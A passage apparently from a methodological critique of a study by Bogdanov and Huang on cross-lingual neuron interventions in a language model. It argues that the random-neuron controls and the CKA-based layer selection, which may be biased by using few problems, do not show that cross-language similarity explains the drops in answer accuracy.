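| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The selected neurons clearly matter for answering questions, but it is less clear that this is because they make activations more similar across languages. After the intervention, translations into Dutch and Italian still stood out from unrelated sentences more than translations into Japanese and Korean did, yet performance fell far more in Dutch and Italian. If the loss of similarity caused the wrong answers, performance should have fallen more in Japanese and Korean. The random neurons used for comparison came from the same layers, but the selection method favours neurons with a large effect on the activation, so equally influential neurons would have been a fairer control.

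Bogdanov and Huang intervened only in the range where CKA was highest, so their results cannot show whether swaps would have worked less well at other layers. Their CKA scores may also be biased upward because they compared at least 2,048 neurons using only 60 to 202 problems as rows, and this bias may differ from layer to layer. A better design would correct the scores for chance and also intervene at some low-scoring layers. If swaps work equally well there, the similarity score has not helped to find the layers where the languages share what the model uses.
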